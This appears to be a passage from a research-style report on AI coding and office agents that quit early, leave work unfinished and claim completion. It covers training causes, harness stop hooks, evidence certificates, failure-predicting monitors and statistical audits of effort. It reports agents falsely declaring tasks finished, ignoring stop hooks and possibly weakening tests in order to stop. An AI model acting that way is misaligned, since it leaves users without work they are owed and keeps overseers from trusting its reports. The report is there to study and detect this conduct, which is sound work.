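Among attempts by the same model at the same number of disks, those that expressed this worry were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed. When they succeeded, they used 54% more tokens. Models that expressed the worry also overestimated how many tokens their answers had taken, by 24% on average, while the others underestimated by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the attempt, so the estimates don't show that a wrong estimate caused a model to quit.

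Igbinedion and colleagues then retrained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to imitate correct solutions in which the model never expressed this worry. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. With seven disks, the rate at which it expressed the worry fell from 63% to 34%, but its accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. With five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. The model became more persistent but still failed most seven-disk puzzles, which suggests that a model that gives up may also lack the ability to finish.

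The filter still mattered. A second copy, trained on all the correct solutions, including those in which the model expressed worry, solved only 46.7% of the five-disk puzzles, well below the original model's rate. The copy apparently learned the worry by imitating those solutions, even though they were correct. A developer could pass on a habit of giving up through such imitation without ever rewarding it.

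Long contexts could also make a model lose track of what it still has to do. That could explain why the problem appeared late in Greenblatt's runs and why giving smaller tasks to fresh agents helped. It doesn't explain why Cognition's trick worked, since the amount of text stayed the same. Setbacks may also lead a model to stop early. One user in the Redwood Research discussion found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave up easily after negative feedback, and worked better when the user described failed tests as useful information and small steps as progress.

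A third possibility is that models copy the human writing they first learn from, in which people leave things for future work and blame deadlines. This could explain why an agent with no deadline cites time constraints. A programmer in the same discussion wrote that Opus 4.6 would identify the right solution, reject it because it would take too long, and apply a quick patch instead. When the programmer insisted on the proper solution, the agent usually completed it in less time than the patch had taken. The agent could overestimate the time in this way if it was estimating how long a person would need.

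Imitation explains the excuses models give better than it explains the timing. If human habits were the whole cause, a model should behave much the same before and after reinforcement learning. A developer could check this by running saved versions from each stage on the same tasks. Another commenter pointed out that organisations also promote people who seem more competent than they are, so people and models may have acquired the same habit for the same reason.

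### Whether commercial pressure works through training

A model that writes less is cheaper to serve, so a provider could reduce its costs by raising the penalty on length. But developers have other reasons for such penalties. *Beyond the Verdict* added one because long responses made training slower and more expensive. The penalty also reduced the number of attempts that timed out and prevented a late decline in the average reward. Shorter responses benefit users too, if the model cuts only waste.

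A penalty rate much higher than users would choose would be more suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished task is worth $50 to a user who pays $25 per million tokens. The extra 40,000 tokens cost the user $1. If they also take ten minutes, and the user values that time at $30 an hour, the total cost is $6. The extra work raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth $10, so the user would want the agent to continue. As a share of the task's value, the user's cost is 0.003 per 1,000 tokens. Training with a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens would teach the model to stop, against the user's interest.

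Outsiders can't make this comparison, because providers don't publish their penalty rates or what they count as a finished task. Internal records could show whether staff chose the rate to reduce serving costs, and whether they kept it after tests showed that it made the model leave work undone. Without those records, the most informative test would be to run two versions of a model that differ only in the penalty on long tasks with hidden checks. This would measure the penalty's effect but wouldn't show why staff chose the rate.

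Commercial pressure also discourages stopping early, because customers complain about unfinished work. Greenblatt expects this pressure to fix faults that are easy to notice and measure, but doubts it will be enough where customers can't tell good work from bad. One commenter said a company that supplies training tasks to Anthropic had told them that Anthropic issued new rules against some of these behaviours at least a month before the essay appeared. If this second-hand report is right, Anthropic was already treating its training tasks as part of the cause.

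### Forecasts and newer models

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts assume tasks that are as hard for the new models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so better results on the old tasks wouldn't be enough to confirm them. He was more confident that models would stop quitting for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. On tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work, he thought similar problems would very likely persist.

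The forecasts run until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 came out within days of the essay, and one user in the discussion found it better at completing whole tasks. *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story, describes Cognition trusting Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, but the story is marketing. Claude Opus 5 still made some false claims of completion in the patient-advocacy cases. Opus 5.5's response to Devoto and colleagues' warnings looks much like what Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, though the tasks were much shorter than Greenblatt's.

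## How does the software around a model affect when it stops?

A model that has learned to stop early can leave work unfinished only if the software around it lets it stop. The same model can therefore seem to put more effort into a task in one product than in another.

### One model in two harnesses

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents office work in seven simulated businesses, such as reconciling accounts, booking freight and planning repairs. Each task consisted of many smaller jobs, or local goals, and the agent succeeded only if it completed all of them and delivered the combined result. A simple program had already completed every task with the simulation's tools, so all of them were possible.

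GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same 50 finance tasks at medium effort in two harnesses. It succeeded on 9 (18%) in the researchers' main harness, which uses the Harbor and Inspect frameworks, and on 42 (84%) in Codex.

The two setups differed in at least three ways. In the main harness, the model had to write each batch of actions in a fixed format and work through a layer of documented procedures, while in Codex it called the finance operations directly. The setups also connected to the model through different providers and used different compaction methods. Because all three changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered. The researchers ran only GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, so the result also doesn't show whether Codex is a better harness in general or just suits OpenAI's own model.

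Early stopping may explain little of the gap. Across all 150 finance tasks in the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 90% of the local goals but succeeded on only 17% of the tasks, so most of its failed runs had done most of the work but got something wrong or left something out. A small change in reliability can have a large effect on tasks like these. If a task had 100 independent jobs, raising the chance of getting each one right from 98% to 99.8% would raise the chance of completing the whole task from 13% to 82%.

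### How task length changes the picture

Early stopping was much clearer in the benchmark as a whole. Liu and colleagues measured a task's length by how much text passed through the tools when their program solved it. Lengths ranged from under 64,000 tokens to about a million. They allowed each agent as many tool calls as the program had needed, plus a margin for mistakes. The last two columns of the table show medians for failed runs that the agent ended itself.

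| Model and task length | Tasks completed | Local goals completed | Allowance unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, shortest | 78.6% | 66.7% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, longest | 8.1% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shortest | 51.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, longest | 1.9% | 17.1% | 53.9% |

On the longest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash typically gave up almost immediately. It completed nearly all of the 16 bookings in the shortest logistics tasks, but only 0.4% of the 224 to 320 bookings in the longest ones, or about one per task. Journeys in the longest tasks had more legs, which made them harder to arrange, but if the model had started at the top of the list and worked for as long as it did on the short tasks, it would probably have completed more than one.

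Grok 4.6 completed 52.4% of the longest tasks in the same harness. In one, it made all 256 bookings in 3,571 attempted tool calls, 170 of which returned errors. The harness therefore allowed long runs, and some models were much more likely than others to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol's finance results suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash might have continued for longer in another harness, but nobody has tested this.

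### Who decides that the work is finished

In the simplest harness, a message without a tool call ends the run. The main SkillHorizon harness has two safeguards against this. It prompts the agent to compare the user's goal with the results it has seen before submitting a final answer. When the agent submits one, the harness prompts it to confirm, and the run ends only if the agent submits again.

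In one document-management task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. The harness asked it to confirm but gave it no new information, such as the number of pages left, and the model confirmed without doing any more work. The instructions also allowed an agent to end with the task incomplete if it said what was missing. An agent could therefore leave 70 pages undone without falsely claiming to have finished.

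Stop hooks have the same weakness if they rely on the agent's own account, as Greenblatt's did. A hook can instead check what the agent has done. In the Hacker News post *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks*, LatencyKills described a hook meant to stop Claude from finishing if it had changed the code without running any tests. According to the post, the hook had worked with earlier models, but Claude 4.7 routinely finished anyway. When asked why, the model replied that it was sorry and had been "prioritizing 'wrapping up'".

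That apology is poor evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. Other programmers in the discussion thought the script was faulty. One pointed out that it returned the exit code for success, and that Claude Code needed a different exit code to block the agent. Another suggested that Claude Code might pass the hook's message to the model as a tool result. Developers train models not to follow instructions in tool results, since a web page or file could contain an attacker's commands, so the model might distrust a legitimate instruction to run the tests. A member of the Claude Code team asked for an example to investigate, but the cause was not established in the thread.

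A more reliable hook would run the tests itself and keep the run open until they passed. It would still depend on the tests, and those in the async conversion would have let the agent stop. It would also need to let the agent stop when it can't complete a task. Otherwise the agent would continue until its budget ran out, or might weaken the tests so that it could stop.

Checklists and reviewing agents can cover requirements that no test captures. A checklist reminds the agent of each requirement, but the agent still decides whether to tick each box. A reviewer is a separate model that reads the work or the record of the run and can send the agent back to keep working. Greenblatt found reviewers more helpful than checklists, but reviewers cost money and can reject finished work.

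### Requiring evidence before a run can end

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a stricter rule called evidence-carrying termination. Someone first writes a contract for the task that lists every required answer, the data it must come from and the calculations allowed. The harness stores the result of each tool call in a ledger. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that cites a stored result for each part of its answer and states how it calculated the value. An ordinary program, not a language model, then checks the certificate.

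Suppose a user asks for the combined March sales of two shops. The agent looks up March for the first shop but April for the second, adds the figures and reports a plausible total. A reviewer who reads only the answer would probably accept it. Under the new rule, the agent has to cite both lookups. The program finds that one is for the wrong month, blocks the run from ending and gives the reason. If both months were right, the program would repeat the addition and accept the total only if it matched.

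Liu first tested the rule on 36 small data tasks, altering each in eight ways to create endings the harness should reject. In some, part of the answer was missing, and in others the agent cited a lookup that never happened. When a model checked its own work, it approved 252 of the 288 faulty endings. The certificate check approved none of them and accepted all 36 correct endings.

In a second experiment, agents worked on new tasks and could continue after a rejection. Each run began either with the work complete or with something missing that the agent could still obtain. The main analysis covers 22 tasks, with three runs from each starting point under each rule.

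| What approved the ending | Premature endings, out of 66 unfinished starts | Finished work sent back, out of 66 | Supported completions, out of 132 | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing completion check | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| The same check within its full controller | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Certificate | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

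Liu mainly compares the certificate with the controller, which can make one attempt to recover when the agent is stuck. The certificate prevented all the premature endings but didn't turn most of them into finished work. Since both methods accepted all 66 runs that started complete, the totals imply that the certificate led to 31 supported completions from the 66 unfinished starts, compared with 26 for the controller. The other 35 certificate runs ended without an approved answer, either because they reached the limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls or for some other reason. Leaving a task openly unfinished is still better for the user than giving an unsupported answer.

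The certificate added an average of 0.9 turns, about 4,650 tokens, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run compared with the controller. Those amounts are small because the tasks were small. A certificate for a long code conversion would have to cover far more claims.

The experiment favours the certificate in other ways too. All the tasks were synthetic, the experiment used a single model setup, and most of the faults corresponded directly to something the program checks. On three types of fault that weren't in the first experiment, the certificate still allowed no premature endings in 18 runs, compared with 6 for the controller. But the method can enforce only the requirements that someone has put in the contract. It suits a request for a sales total much better than one to investigate why sales fell, where nobody knows in advance which facts the answer needs. The check also confirms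 only that an answer follows from the recorded data, not that the data are true.

### What the agent knows about its budget and its past

A harness can show the agent how much budget it has. The agents in SkillHorizon received their tool allowance with their instructions, but many still stopped with most of it left, as also happened in BABA-Bench. This may be because a budget limits how much an agent can do without indicating how much the user wants done.

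Cognition found that the apparent size of a limit can matter more than its real size, and a stated budget gave Greenblatt's agent a reason to finish early. A developer who wants a long run to continue may do better to specify what the agent must complete before the run can end, and to mention the budget only if the agent needs to plan around it.

Compaction can also make an agent's later steps less reliable. The main SkillHorizon harness compacted the history when it reached about 200,000 tokens. Among steps that depended on an earlier result, Liu and colleagues found that 84.5% passed their first check when the result was still in the agent's context, compared with 77.2% when compaction had removed it. The difference was largest in document work, where the rate fell from 87.3% to 67.6%.

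Agents could look up the missing results again, and 89.8% of the steps with missing results eventually passed, compared with 91.8% of the others. But those steps needed about twice as many extra checks, and an agent reluctant to make them would leave the error in place. The comparison isn't controlled, because the steps in the two groups could differ in difficulty and timing.

Runs with at least one compaction completed 71.3% of their local goals, while runs without one completed 37.0%, even after the researchers weighted the same combinations of model, business and task length equally. This gap doesn't mean that compaction helps, because an agent that quits after a few hundred tool calls never fills its context and so never reaches compaction. Compaction also can't explain many of the early stops, including the one after 11 of 81 pages, which came before any compaction.

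### When one agent's effort helps another

Some harnesses divide a long job between several agents so that each works with a shorter history. This creates a new version of moral hazard, because an agent that checks a fact may use up its own token budget while the agent that does the next part gets the benefit.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* isolates this conflict in a text game for two agents. Each agent sees a list of options and their values, but one option is secretly unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but its partner can spend points to find out and then leave a warning on a shared board. In the standard game, the agent making the query loses 0.10 points and gives up an easy question about its own case worth 0.35. A correct final choice is worth 0.15, and the team gets another 0.50 if both choices are correct.

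If both agents query and use the warnings, they score 0.55 on average (0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10), but if both answer the easy question instead, they score 0.35 and usually choose an unsafe option. GPT-5.6 Sol always made the query, and its team always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 queried 90% of the time and succeeded in 78% of games, while Muse Spark 1.1 queried 51% of the time and succeeded in 22%. Claude Fable 5 queried 27% of the time and never succeeded. Many smaller open models rarely queried, or queried but failed to pass on what they had learned.

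Raising the price of the query made GPT-5.6 Sol less helpful. It queried 99% of the time at a price of 0.15, 70% at 0.30, and 4% at 0.40. The two strategies are worth the same at 0.30.

A second experiment varied how much of the team's reward went to the agent that paid for the query. The partner followed a script, so a query always led to success and no query always led to failure. If the agent's share is α and the price is *k*, the query brings it 2 × α × 0.50 = α points and costs it 0.35 + *k*. The agent gains from querying only if α is greater than 0.35 + *k*. At a price of 0.10, for example, it needs more than 45% of the reward to gain, although the team benefits from the query at any share.

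GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It never queried when querying would have lost it a net 0.05 points, and always did when it would have gained 0.05. Opus 4.8 queried in 46% of the cases where this was against its own interest, and Fable 5 in 98%, even though both correctly identified which choice would earn more points. In some of their explanations, they prioritized protecting the partner from the unsafe option. Fable 5's rate was only 27% in the full game, so its helpfulness depended heavily on how the game presented the choice.

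The paper also simulated a developer improving an agent's instructions by trial and error, using an automatic method that rewrote the prompts to raise the game score. Muse Spark 1.1's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the standard game, the unsafe option always had the highest value, so the new prompts instructed the agent to avoid that option without asking. With the same prompts, the agent succeeded only 12.5% of the time when the game no longer followed this pattern, and never when the pattern was reversed.

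Another method, CREDIT, compared versions of each game that looked identical but had different hidden answers. It rewarded a query only if the query improved the result in every version. With prompts from this method, Muse Spark 1.1 always queried and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. A developer who tunes a harness on predictable test tasks could similarly remove a check that seems useless on those tasks but that users need.

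The game's results show that some models put less effort into something useful when their instructions say that effort lowers their own payoff. They don't show that agents in products neglect each other. The game has short rounds and states each agent's payoff in points, while an agent in a real harness doesn't pay for its tokens and usually has no separate reward. A harness could create the same situation by giving each agent its own small budget and judging it only on its own part. A shared budget for checks would avoid this.

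### Ending runs on purpose to save computing

A harness can also end a run that the agent would have continued. The user gets unfinished work, though this isn't an early stop in the usual sense because the agent didn't choose it. The argument for doing this is that failed runs cost money too, and they often show signs that they are going to fail.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on finished coding runs to monitor agents for those signs. At step 5 and every third step after that, the monitor reads the agent's three most recent steps and estimates the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the harness ends the run. The researchers set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs in a separate sample. They then replayed recorded runs to see what the monitor would have saved.

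| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

In the setting shown in the third row, the monitor stopped 70 runs, 40 of which would have solved the task. The number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104. Total spending fell by about 45%, so the cost per solved task still went down, and that measure alone would make the result look like a success. The threshold was far less safe than it had been in the calibration sample. Liang and colleagues suggest this is partly because successful runs were longer on this benchmark, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake.

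Stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of the running cost it avoids is greater than the cost of monitoring, as a share of the same total, plus the share of successes lost. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 was much better than the small monitor at recognising Claude Sonnet 4.6's failing runs. But using it as the monitor avoided 16% of the running cost and added 45%, so each solved task cost 35% more. When GPT-5.6 Sol monitored GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitoring cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 cost of the runs themselves.

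This formula counts a lost success only as a loss of efficiency, but a user may value that success far more highly. In the first row of the table, the monitor saved roughly $1.55 in total but lost three solved tasks, a saving of about 50 cents per lost solution. Few people who wanted a bug fixed would accept that trade. A company running thousands of low-value tasks might, especially if it could rerun the ones the monitor stopped.

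Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, instead predicted failure from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their probes, which are simple statistical models, could often do this from the first round or two, when the agent's visible behaviour still showed little sign of failure. In a crafting game, stopping the runs predicted to fail reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's token use by 60.2% when the researchers aimed to keep 90% of successful runs, and by 45.0% when they aimed to keep 95%. The smallest reduction at the 90% target across their six settings was 24.7%, in an online shopping task.

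Checking a run repeatedly makes it harder to meet a target for the share of good runs let through. Two checks that each let 98% of good runs through may let only 96% through together, because they can stop different runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the thresholds for all the checks jointly. They also calculate that certifying a 99% target with 95% confidence would take at least 299 new successful runs, with none stopped by the checks. They tested only small models in simple environments, so the savings might not carry over to long professional tasks. The method needs access to the model's activations, so the provider of a closed model can use it but its users can't.

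When an agent runs on a personal computer, stopping it early saves the user energy but can also lose them the result. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that can stop agents running on a laptop. It uses signals the model already produces, such as its confidence in each token and whether it is repeating itself. On difficult web-research and coding tasks, the monitor cut wasted energy by 15–20% and lost less than 5% of successes. The calculation also counts as waste the energy spent on runs that would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them, which is fairer than counting only the savings.

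Pham and colleagues suggest that users or providers could deploy such a monitor. Under a flat-rate subscription, a provider that deployed one would keep the savings, while the subscriber would lose the stopped runs. These papers propose methods and aren't evidence that any provider ends subscribers' runs this way. Liang and colleagues warn that such a policy can reduce an agent's success rate without anyone noticing. A harness that told the user it had stopped a run and offered to resume it would remove much of that danger.

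### The cost of making an agent continue

A harness that makes ending harder adds work to every run, including those already complete. In Liu's second experiment, the language model that read the full record sent back 21 of 66 finished runs and let 18 of 66 unfinished ones end. Given 100 runs, 90 of them complete, a reviewer with those error rates would return about 29 finished runs and 7 unfinished ones, so about four-fifths of the extra work would be pointless. The same reviewer would be much more useful with an agent that left half its tasks unfinished.

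Extra attempts also become less productive. On the shortest tasks in SkillHorizon, agents fixed 84.4% of failed jobs within three further checks, and allowing seven checks raised this only to 87.9%. On the longest tasks, the figure rose from 69.6% to 73.0%. A harness that required another attempt might still have helped, because agents made no further attempt at some of the remaining jobs.

A larger overall allowance of tool calls did help runs that had hit a problem. Liu and colleagues compared these runs at two points: when the agent had made as many calls as the reference program needed, and after it had used some or all of the extra calls allowed for mistakes. Between those points, the success rate rose from 13.6% to 70.8% on the shortest tasks. On the longest, it rose from 5.3% to 27.4%, while the share of local goals completed rose only from 51.2% to 56.9%. Much of the extra work on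 the longest tasks went into finishing runs that were already nearly done, and it did little for runs that were far behind.

Forcing a model to continue can also bloat the work or make the result worse, as some of Greenblatt's countermeasures did. One programmer in the Hacker News discussion reported that in some turns, Claude went through a loop of four stop hooks before ending the loop itself. Such loops use extra tokens or make the user wait, and they may produce extra files, tests or explanations that somebody then has to read.

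Developers can limit this overhead by matching the check to the task. A fast test suite can run every time the agent tries to finish, while a full review by another model makes more sense when a mistake would be serious or the agent often leaves work out. The harness also needs to accept an honest report that the agent is stuck. The certificate system treats being stuck as a separate outcome from completion. A failed check alone doesn't count as being stuck, because the agent may still have a way to get the missing evidence.

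## How can users and auditors detect reduced effort?

A check in the harness can catch an unfinished run, but it can't show whether the agent does less than it did last month or whether the provider is delivering the effort level the user selected. Each of these questions needs different data.

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Did the agent finish the work? | The result, a verifier that the agent can't see, the agent's closing message, and the budget it used |
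| Did the agent do less than before? | Results on the same tasks from both periods, with the model, effort setting and harness version for each |
| Did the provider deliver the model and effort the user paid for? | Answers at different effort levels, trusted samples from the claimed model, or proofs from the provider |

An agent may leave half a job undone even when it runs at the effort level the user paid for, and a provider may deliver less than the user paid for without causing any task to fail.

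### Measuring unfinished work

Suppose an agent has to convert 100 functions. It converts 60, reports that it has finished, and stops after using 40% of its budget. When someone tells it to continue, it converts 30 more.

| Measure | Calculation | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | Requirements that pass the hidden verifier, divided by all requirements | 60% |
| False-finish rate | Runs that the agent ended with budget left and wrongly called complete, divided by all runs | Counts as one false finish |
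| Unused budget at the stop | Budget left, divided by budget allowed | 60% |
| Gain from continuing | Score after continuing, minus score at the stop | 30 points |

The tests should be hidden from the agent, which may otherwise satisfy them without meeting the requirements. Even hidden tests can miss problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. A person should therefore review a sample of the runs that pass.

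The tasks should be private too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that this public benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its tasks or solutions in training. A model that remembers a solution can score well with little effort.

A false-finish rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. *AgentXploit* (2026), which concerns automated security testing of AI agents, classified how 216 Codex runs ended. In 92 of them, the agent declared that it had finished but the verifier rejected the result, and 88 of those runs had budget left. Counting only those 88, the false-finish rate was 41% of all runs, or 66% of the 133 unsuccessful ones. The median unused budget across the 92 runs was 42%.

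To detect reduced effort, a tester can save a copy of the work when the agent stops, tell the agent to continue, and grade both versions. Any improvement shows what the agent could still have done. This is better evidence than unused budget alone, because an efficient agent also finishes with budget to spare. The tester should keep the better version, since later edits can make the work worse. In Zheng and colleagues' data, using each run's last attempt instead of its best lowered scores by about 8 points.

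Telling an agent to continue also implies that something is missing. Testers should therefore give the same instruction to some agents that have finished, to see how often they make pointless or harmful changes. If the stopped runs can't be restarted, testers can compare them with similar runs that kept going to get a rougher estimate of what further work would have achieved.

When an agent does less, auditors also need to tell whether it cut useful work or waste. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) calculated in hindsight how much coding agents could have saved, without losing quality, by stopping or choosing a version when their own tests passed. For Qwen3.6-27B, the saving was 57% of the cost in one harness and 25% in another, so if that model began using a quarter fewer tokens, the change might be an improvement. But on unfamiliar code, a simple rule that stopped each run at the first passed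 test cut costs by 27.3% and lowered the success rate by 1.3 points, so some of the work after a passed test was useful.

### Why small declines escape notice

A team can check whether an agent has become worse by running and grading a fixed set of test tasks every week or month. Behavioural counts, such as file reads per edit or the number of times a stop hook fires, can give an early warning, but only the graded results show whether the work got worse.

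Small declines are hard to detect because success rates vary by chance. Suppose the true success rate falls from 80% to 77%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it uses different, independent tasks in each period, the number it needs per period is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

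The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

At 50 tasks a day, collecting each sample would take about two months. One day's score would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a real drop of 3 points would not stand out from ordinary daily variation.

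Agents' scores also vary when the tasks stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 500 coding tasks ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting. The gap between the best and worst score for the same combination ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of tokens. Two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and that small difference led the agent to a different solution.

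Some models' scores vary more between runs than others'. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on changing web applications, repeated its evaluation three times for several models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A team should measure the variation in its own setup before deciding what counts as a decline.

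### Testing the same tasks twice

Running the same tasks in both periods reduces how many are needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. If the model is no worse, a changed result is as likely to be an improvement as a decline.

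Suppose an agent passes 800 of 1,000 tasks in March and 770 in April. If the two months used different tasks, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 10% of the time. If they used the same tasks, and 65 went from pass to fail while 35 went from fail to pass, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The paired results are much stronger evidence of a decline, even though the monthly scores are the same in both cases.

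The benefit depends on the flip rate, the share of tasks whose result changes between the two periods. Detecting the same 3-point fall requires approximately (1.96 + 0.84)² × flip rate / 0.03² tasks.

| Design | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Different tasks | 2,900 |
| Same tasks, 20% flip | 1,740 |
| Same tasks, 10% flip | 870 |
| Same tasks, 5% flip | 430 |

Kübler and colleagues tested a small model on questions and short problems at temperature zero. When they reran it, or changed only the hardware or serving software, 1.3% to 2.8% of the results flipped. Agents are much less consistent. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% in all five. This implies two runs would disagree on roughly 11% to 16% of tasks. For a weaker model, DeepSWE-preview, the same calculation gives 15% to 22%. At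 those rates, a team would need about 900 to 2,000 tasks to detect a 3-point fall in the share of tasks solved.

A team with fewer tasks can run each one several times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that, with 500 coding tasks, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of the whole set, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36.

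Dropping tasks whose result never varies also saves money. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with a little randomness, and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing those nearly halved the set, but the remaining questions still included 86% and 89% of those whose result changed when the model was compressed in two different ways. An effort audit should still keep some tasks that the agent always passes, because a large cut in effort might make it fail them for the first time.

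A statistically significant difference between two periods can still mislead if each period had only one run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych in which up to 26% of comparisons between two identical systems appeared significant at the 5% level, because each comparison used one score per system. With agents, a slow server or a missing software package could make many tasks fail on the same day. Spreading the runs over several days helps, as does testing an unchanged open model on the same tasks. If the open model's score also falls, the test environment is probably the cause.

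### Testing whether higher effort was delivered

A user may buy access through a relay, a company that forwards requests to the provider and returns the answers. The relay can change the effort setting without telling anyone. Like a provider, it has an incentive to lower effort when users pay a fixed fee and to raise it when it adds a markup to each token. It can also falsify the token count and delay an answer to make the model seem to be thinking.

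In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) propose a test called SWAP that doesn't rely on token counts or response times. The auditor sends the same problem twice, once at the effort level the user paid for and once at a lower level, and tries to reject the null hypothesis that the relay treats both requests the same way. Under that hypothesis, the two answers are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the better one.

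The problems are puzzles whose answers a program can score. One type uses the game of Nim, in which players take stones from several heaps and whoever takes the last stone wins. The model has to find a winning first move. For every pair of requests, the auditor generates new heaps of similar difficulty so that the relay can't rely on stored answers. The auditor also tosses a coin to decide which request to send first. The program then records whether the paid answer was better, worse or tied.

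To combine the results, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and always bets the same fraction *f* of their money that the paid answer will be better. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*, while a tie changes nothing. The best fraction depends on the unknown difference between the effort levels, so SWAP averages over all fractions from 0 to 1. After *s* wins and *l* losses, the evidence is:

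*E* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 + *f*)<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − *f*)<sup>*l*</sup> d*f*

The auditor certifies the relay when *E* reaches 20. If the paid answer wins seven times without a loss, *E* is about 32. With one loss, it needs ten wins to be certified.

If the relay treats both requests alike, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the evidence after every pair and stop at any time, and the chance of wrongly certifying such a relay stays at or below 5%. A conventional test loses its guarantee if the auditor keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result.

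The number of pairs needed depends on how often the answers differ in quality and, when they do, how often the paid answer is better. If half the pairs are ties and the paid answer wins 90% of the rest, an honest relay needs about 16 pairs. If the paid answer wins only 70%, the relay needs about 73. An audit ends without a certificate after three times the expected number of pairs, with a minimum of 20.

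### What the effort audits found

Zhang and colleagues tried SWAP on 27 models from 11 providers and could audit 20 of them. Certificates cost from about $0.001 to $3.70, the highest being for Claude Opus 5.5. They also tested SWAP on a relay they built themselves, so that they would know when it lowered the effort. SWAP certified every honest service and 3.7% of those that lowered the effort. When the relay also delayed its answers to hide the change, SWAP certified none of those services.

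They then made 89 audits of seven commercial relays and certified 69. They classified 9 of the other 20 as downgrades and 11 as upgrades, and six of the seven relays had at least one failure. Audits of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on four relays gave three different results:

| Relay | Score at paid effort | Score at low effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | Certified |
| B | 1.00 | 0.11 | Certified |
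| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | Downgrade |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | Upgrade |

On relay C, the model answered badly at both effort settings, as if neither request had received the extra reasoning. On relay G, it answered well at both. One relay ran low-effort requests at a higher level, and a request there cost about five times as much as on a relay that followed the setting.

Failing to get a certificate doesn't prove that a relay cheated, because the 5% guarantee limits only false certificates and honest services can fail more often than that. SWAP decides between a downgrade and an upgrade by comparing the average of all the answers with a midpoint from earlier tests on a trusted connection, so small differences can reverse the result. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 at the higher setting and 0.70 at the lower one on one relay, which SWAP counted as a downgrade. On another relay it scored 0.90 and 0.72, which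 SWAP counted as an upgrade. Both relays still gave much better answers at the higher setting, so these two cases are far weaker evidence of cheating than the Gemini results.

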